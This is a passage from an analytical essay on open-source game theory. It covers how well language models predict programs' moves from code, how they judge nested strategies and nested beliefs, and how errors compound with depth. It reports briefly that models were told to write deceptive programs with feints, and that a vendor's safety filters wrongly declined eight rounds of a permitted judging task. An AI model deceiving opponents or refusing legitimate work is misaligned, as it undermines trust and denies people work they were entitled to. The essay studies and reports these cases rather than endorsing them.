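Time limits can also mislead someone who reads a program's code. In *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a program called BudgetBot simulates its opponent for at most one second, copies the result, and defects if time runs out. A reader would rightly conclude that BudgetBot reciprocates cooperation, but it can still run out of time against a grounded fair bot and defect.

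### Language models that read code

A program could also use a language model to predict an opponent's move from the opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well a model can do this on 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten of the first rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to get the right answer.

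They removed all comments from the code, and in the hardest version of the test they also replaced every name with a meaningless string. The table shows the share of correct answers for eight of the twelve models:

| Model | Original names, immediate answer | Original names, reasoning first | Scrambled names, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4% | 75.1% | 65.6% |
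| GPT-4o Mini | 49.4% | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | – | 87.6% | 84.2% |

The last two models always reason before answering. o4-mini got the best result in any version, 88.0%, when the researchers disguised only the class names. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

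The models had more difficulty with programs that use randomness, perhaps partly because of the test. A program that defects at random 5% of the time gets through ten rounds without defecting in about 60% of runs. Even a perfect reader couldn't be sure how the researchers had labelled it.

Suppose two grounded fair bots used a predictor that is right 88% of the time at every level, with independent errors that are equally likely in both directions. Then δ is 0.12, and the decay formula gives a cooperation rate of 72% at depth three and 53% at depth ten. With random depth, the bots cooperate 66% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 90% at ε = 0.5. The incentives allow an ε of up to 0.56, so cooperation is still possible, but a bot with such a high ε loses a lot to DefectBot.

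The assumption about direction matters a great deal here. An overall accuracy doesn't determine how the errors divide between α and β. If half of the tested programs were cooperative, an accuracy of 88% would mean that α and β add up to 24%, and any of these splits would fit:

| α | β | Cooperation between two bots at ε = 0.1 | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0% | 32% | 1.30 |
| 12% | 12% | 66% | 1.62 |
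| 0% | 24% | 100% | 1.95 |

A benchmark that reported the two error rates separately would therefore be much more useful for this purpose than one with a slightly more accurate model.

The test also shows only how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates, and a program can treat such an opponent well and everyone else badly. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that runs its opponent with no program as input. CooperateBot doesn't look at its input, so it cooperates, and the program copies that. An opponent that tries to run its input crashes, and the program defects. So even if a model predicts this program's behaviour against CooperateBot perfectly, the prediction doesn't show how the program will treat a fair bot.

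The 239 programs also weren't written to mislead a reader. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told language models to write programs that deceive the opponent where this helps. These programs included feints but didn't score much better than their opponents. That is mildly reassuring about β, though payoffs only indirectly measure how often the deception worked.

Even if 88% were the right figure, it would apply to only one level of prediction. An owner with such a predictor could run it once on the opponent's whole program and have the bot act on the result. The bot would then cooperate with a cooperative opponent 88% of the time, compared with 66% if every program in the chain made its own prediction.

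### Judging a player who is judging you

Asking once works only if the predictor can handle an opponent whose move depends on one's own. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had language models do this with strategies written in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it. The dictator's strategy may depend on the text of the other player's strategy, and a language model reads both texts and decides what the dictator does.

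Glass used nine strategies, which gives 81 ordered pairs, including each strategy paired with itself. Claude Opus 4.6 judged every pair, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then judged them again. Sol agreed with Opus on 79 pairs, Fable agreed with Opus on 78, and Sol and Fable agreed with each other on 76. The five disputed pairs all involved borderline questions about how a strategy treats others, such as whether a strategy that shares with exploiters deserves punishment.

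If the majority was always right, Sol was wrong 2.5% of the time, Fable 3.7% and Opus never. But these figures measure only agreement, so they could miss any number of errors that all three models share. No two models dissented on the same pair, but this is almost no evidence that their errors are independent. Sol dissented only twice and Fable three times, and with so few dissents, independent errors would overlap less than one time in ten.

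One kind of failure in this experiment clearly wasn't independent. Anthropic's safety filters wrongly declined eight of Fable's 81 rounds, so an older model judged them instead. All eight involved the same strategy, which appears in only 17 of the pairs. A bot that defected whenever its predictor refused to answer would have acted wrongly in about half of the pairs that included this strategy and correctly in all the others.

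Glass's strategies also include Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking both fit the rule, just as every value of c fits two programs that copy each other. With all three models, the result was sharing. Their common bias helped here because it settled a question that the texts leave open. If two judges had opposite biases, one Mirror would share and the other would take. In Glass's game, however, the model's ruling is the dictator's move, so the ruling cannot be wrong about that move.

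### Whether accuracy falls with nesting

Psychologists test nested judgements with stories. A first-order question asks where Amy thinks the cake is, a second-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long question can be easy. If all the characters watched someone move the cake, and know that the others watched, a reader can answer from that event alone, however many characters the question names.

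They therefore wrote stories in which each added layer depends on a different event. They asked four models 200 questions of each order, without any special prompting. The last column of the table, which isn't from the paper, shows what the average would be if every layer were as accurate as the first and errors were independent and never cancelled out.

| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average | Constant accuracy per layer |
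|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 21.9% | 21.5% |

The average roughly follows the last column, but partly by coincidence. If each layer were as easy as the first, GPT-6 Sol would score 66% at fifth order, but it actually scored 36%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would score 8%, but it scored 14%. First-order accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at higher orders, and for the best model it gives far too high an estimate. The small rise at fifth order may also be an artefact, since the right answer there is often one of the earliest locations in the story, which a model could name by luck.

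An older test, Hi-ToM, shows a gentler decline. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B correctly answers 100% of questions about the object's real location, 78% of first-order questions, 60% of second-order, 58% of third-order and 45% of fourth-order. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), each question has 15 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 7%. But You and colleagues found that only 2.5% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions depend on four different events. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer is also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location.

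Such shortcuts are a flaw in a test of reasoning, but they may accurately reflect what happens between two grounded fair bots, since A, B's simulation of A and the next simulation all cooperate. You et al. found that models often mistakenly use the evidence for a shallower belief. That mistake would do no harm against a grounded fair bot, but it would matter against an opponent such as PrudentBot, which treats different opponents differently. A model can also repeat this mistake at every level, so it would be unwise to treat errors at different levels as independent.

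### People

People found the questions difficult too. In a small pilot, You and colleagues gave participants three stories that they couldn't reread while answering. Participants answered a third of the questions designed to rule out shortcuts correctly, but only 6.7% of those at fourth order. When fourth-order questions allowed a shortcut, they got 41.7% right. Some of the errors must be failures of memory, and three stories are too few for a reliable estimate, but the size of the gap suggests that people often answer deep questions without nested reasoning.

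Economists have used a similar idea in game theory. In Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's model of noisy introspection, a player in a one-shot game thinks about what the other player will do, what the other player expects, and so on. Each step is noisier than the last, and after enough steps the reasoning is close to random guessing.

Suppose the grounded fair bot's errors follow this pattern, with a rate of 1% for the simulation that the real program runs, doubling at each deeper level up to 50%. The bot then cooperates 59% of the time at depth six, compared with 94% if the rate stays at 1%. Averaged over random depths, two bots cooperate 71% of the time at ε = 0.1, compared with 92% with a constant rate. At ε = 0.5, they cooperate 97% of the time, compared with 99%, because few runs go deep enough to reach the highest error rates.

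A person has to hold all the layers of a nested question in mind at once, so there is good reason to expect errors to grow with depth. Programs needn't have this problem. When a grounded fair bot simulates its opponent, the simulated program runs the same code it would run in a real game, and that code doesn't get harder to run at greater depth unless time or memory runs short. Growing errors are more of a concern for a language model that tries to answer a whole nested question in one go.

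### Writing the events down first

You et al. also tested a workaround. A model reads the story once and records who learned of each event and who knew they had learned of it. An ordinary program then works out the nested beliefs from that record. On 500 of the questions, the four models averaged 76.6% this way, compared with about 55% when they reasoned step by step in words.

The decline with depth largely disappeared. GPT-6 Sol scored 89%, 70%, 67%, 76% and 90% from first to fifth order, compared with 94%, 58%, 52%, 42% and 44% for step-by-step reasoning. Errors no longer multiply from layer to layer, a benefit similar to that of giving simulated players one common history. The remaining errors are mostly in the record, because the program that reads it follows fixed rules. Asking the same question again from the same record will therefore repeat them.
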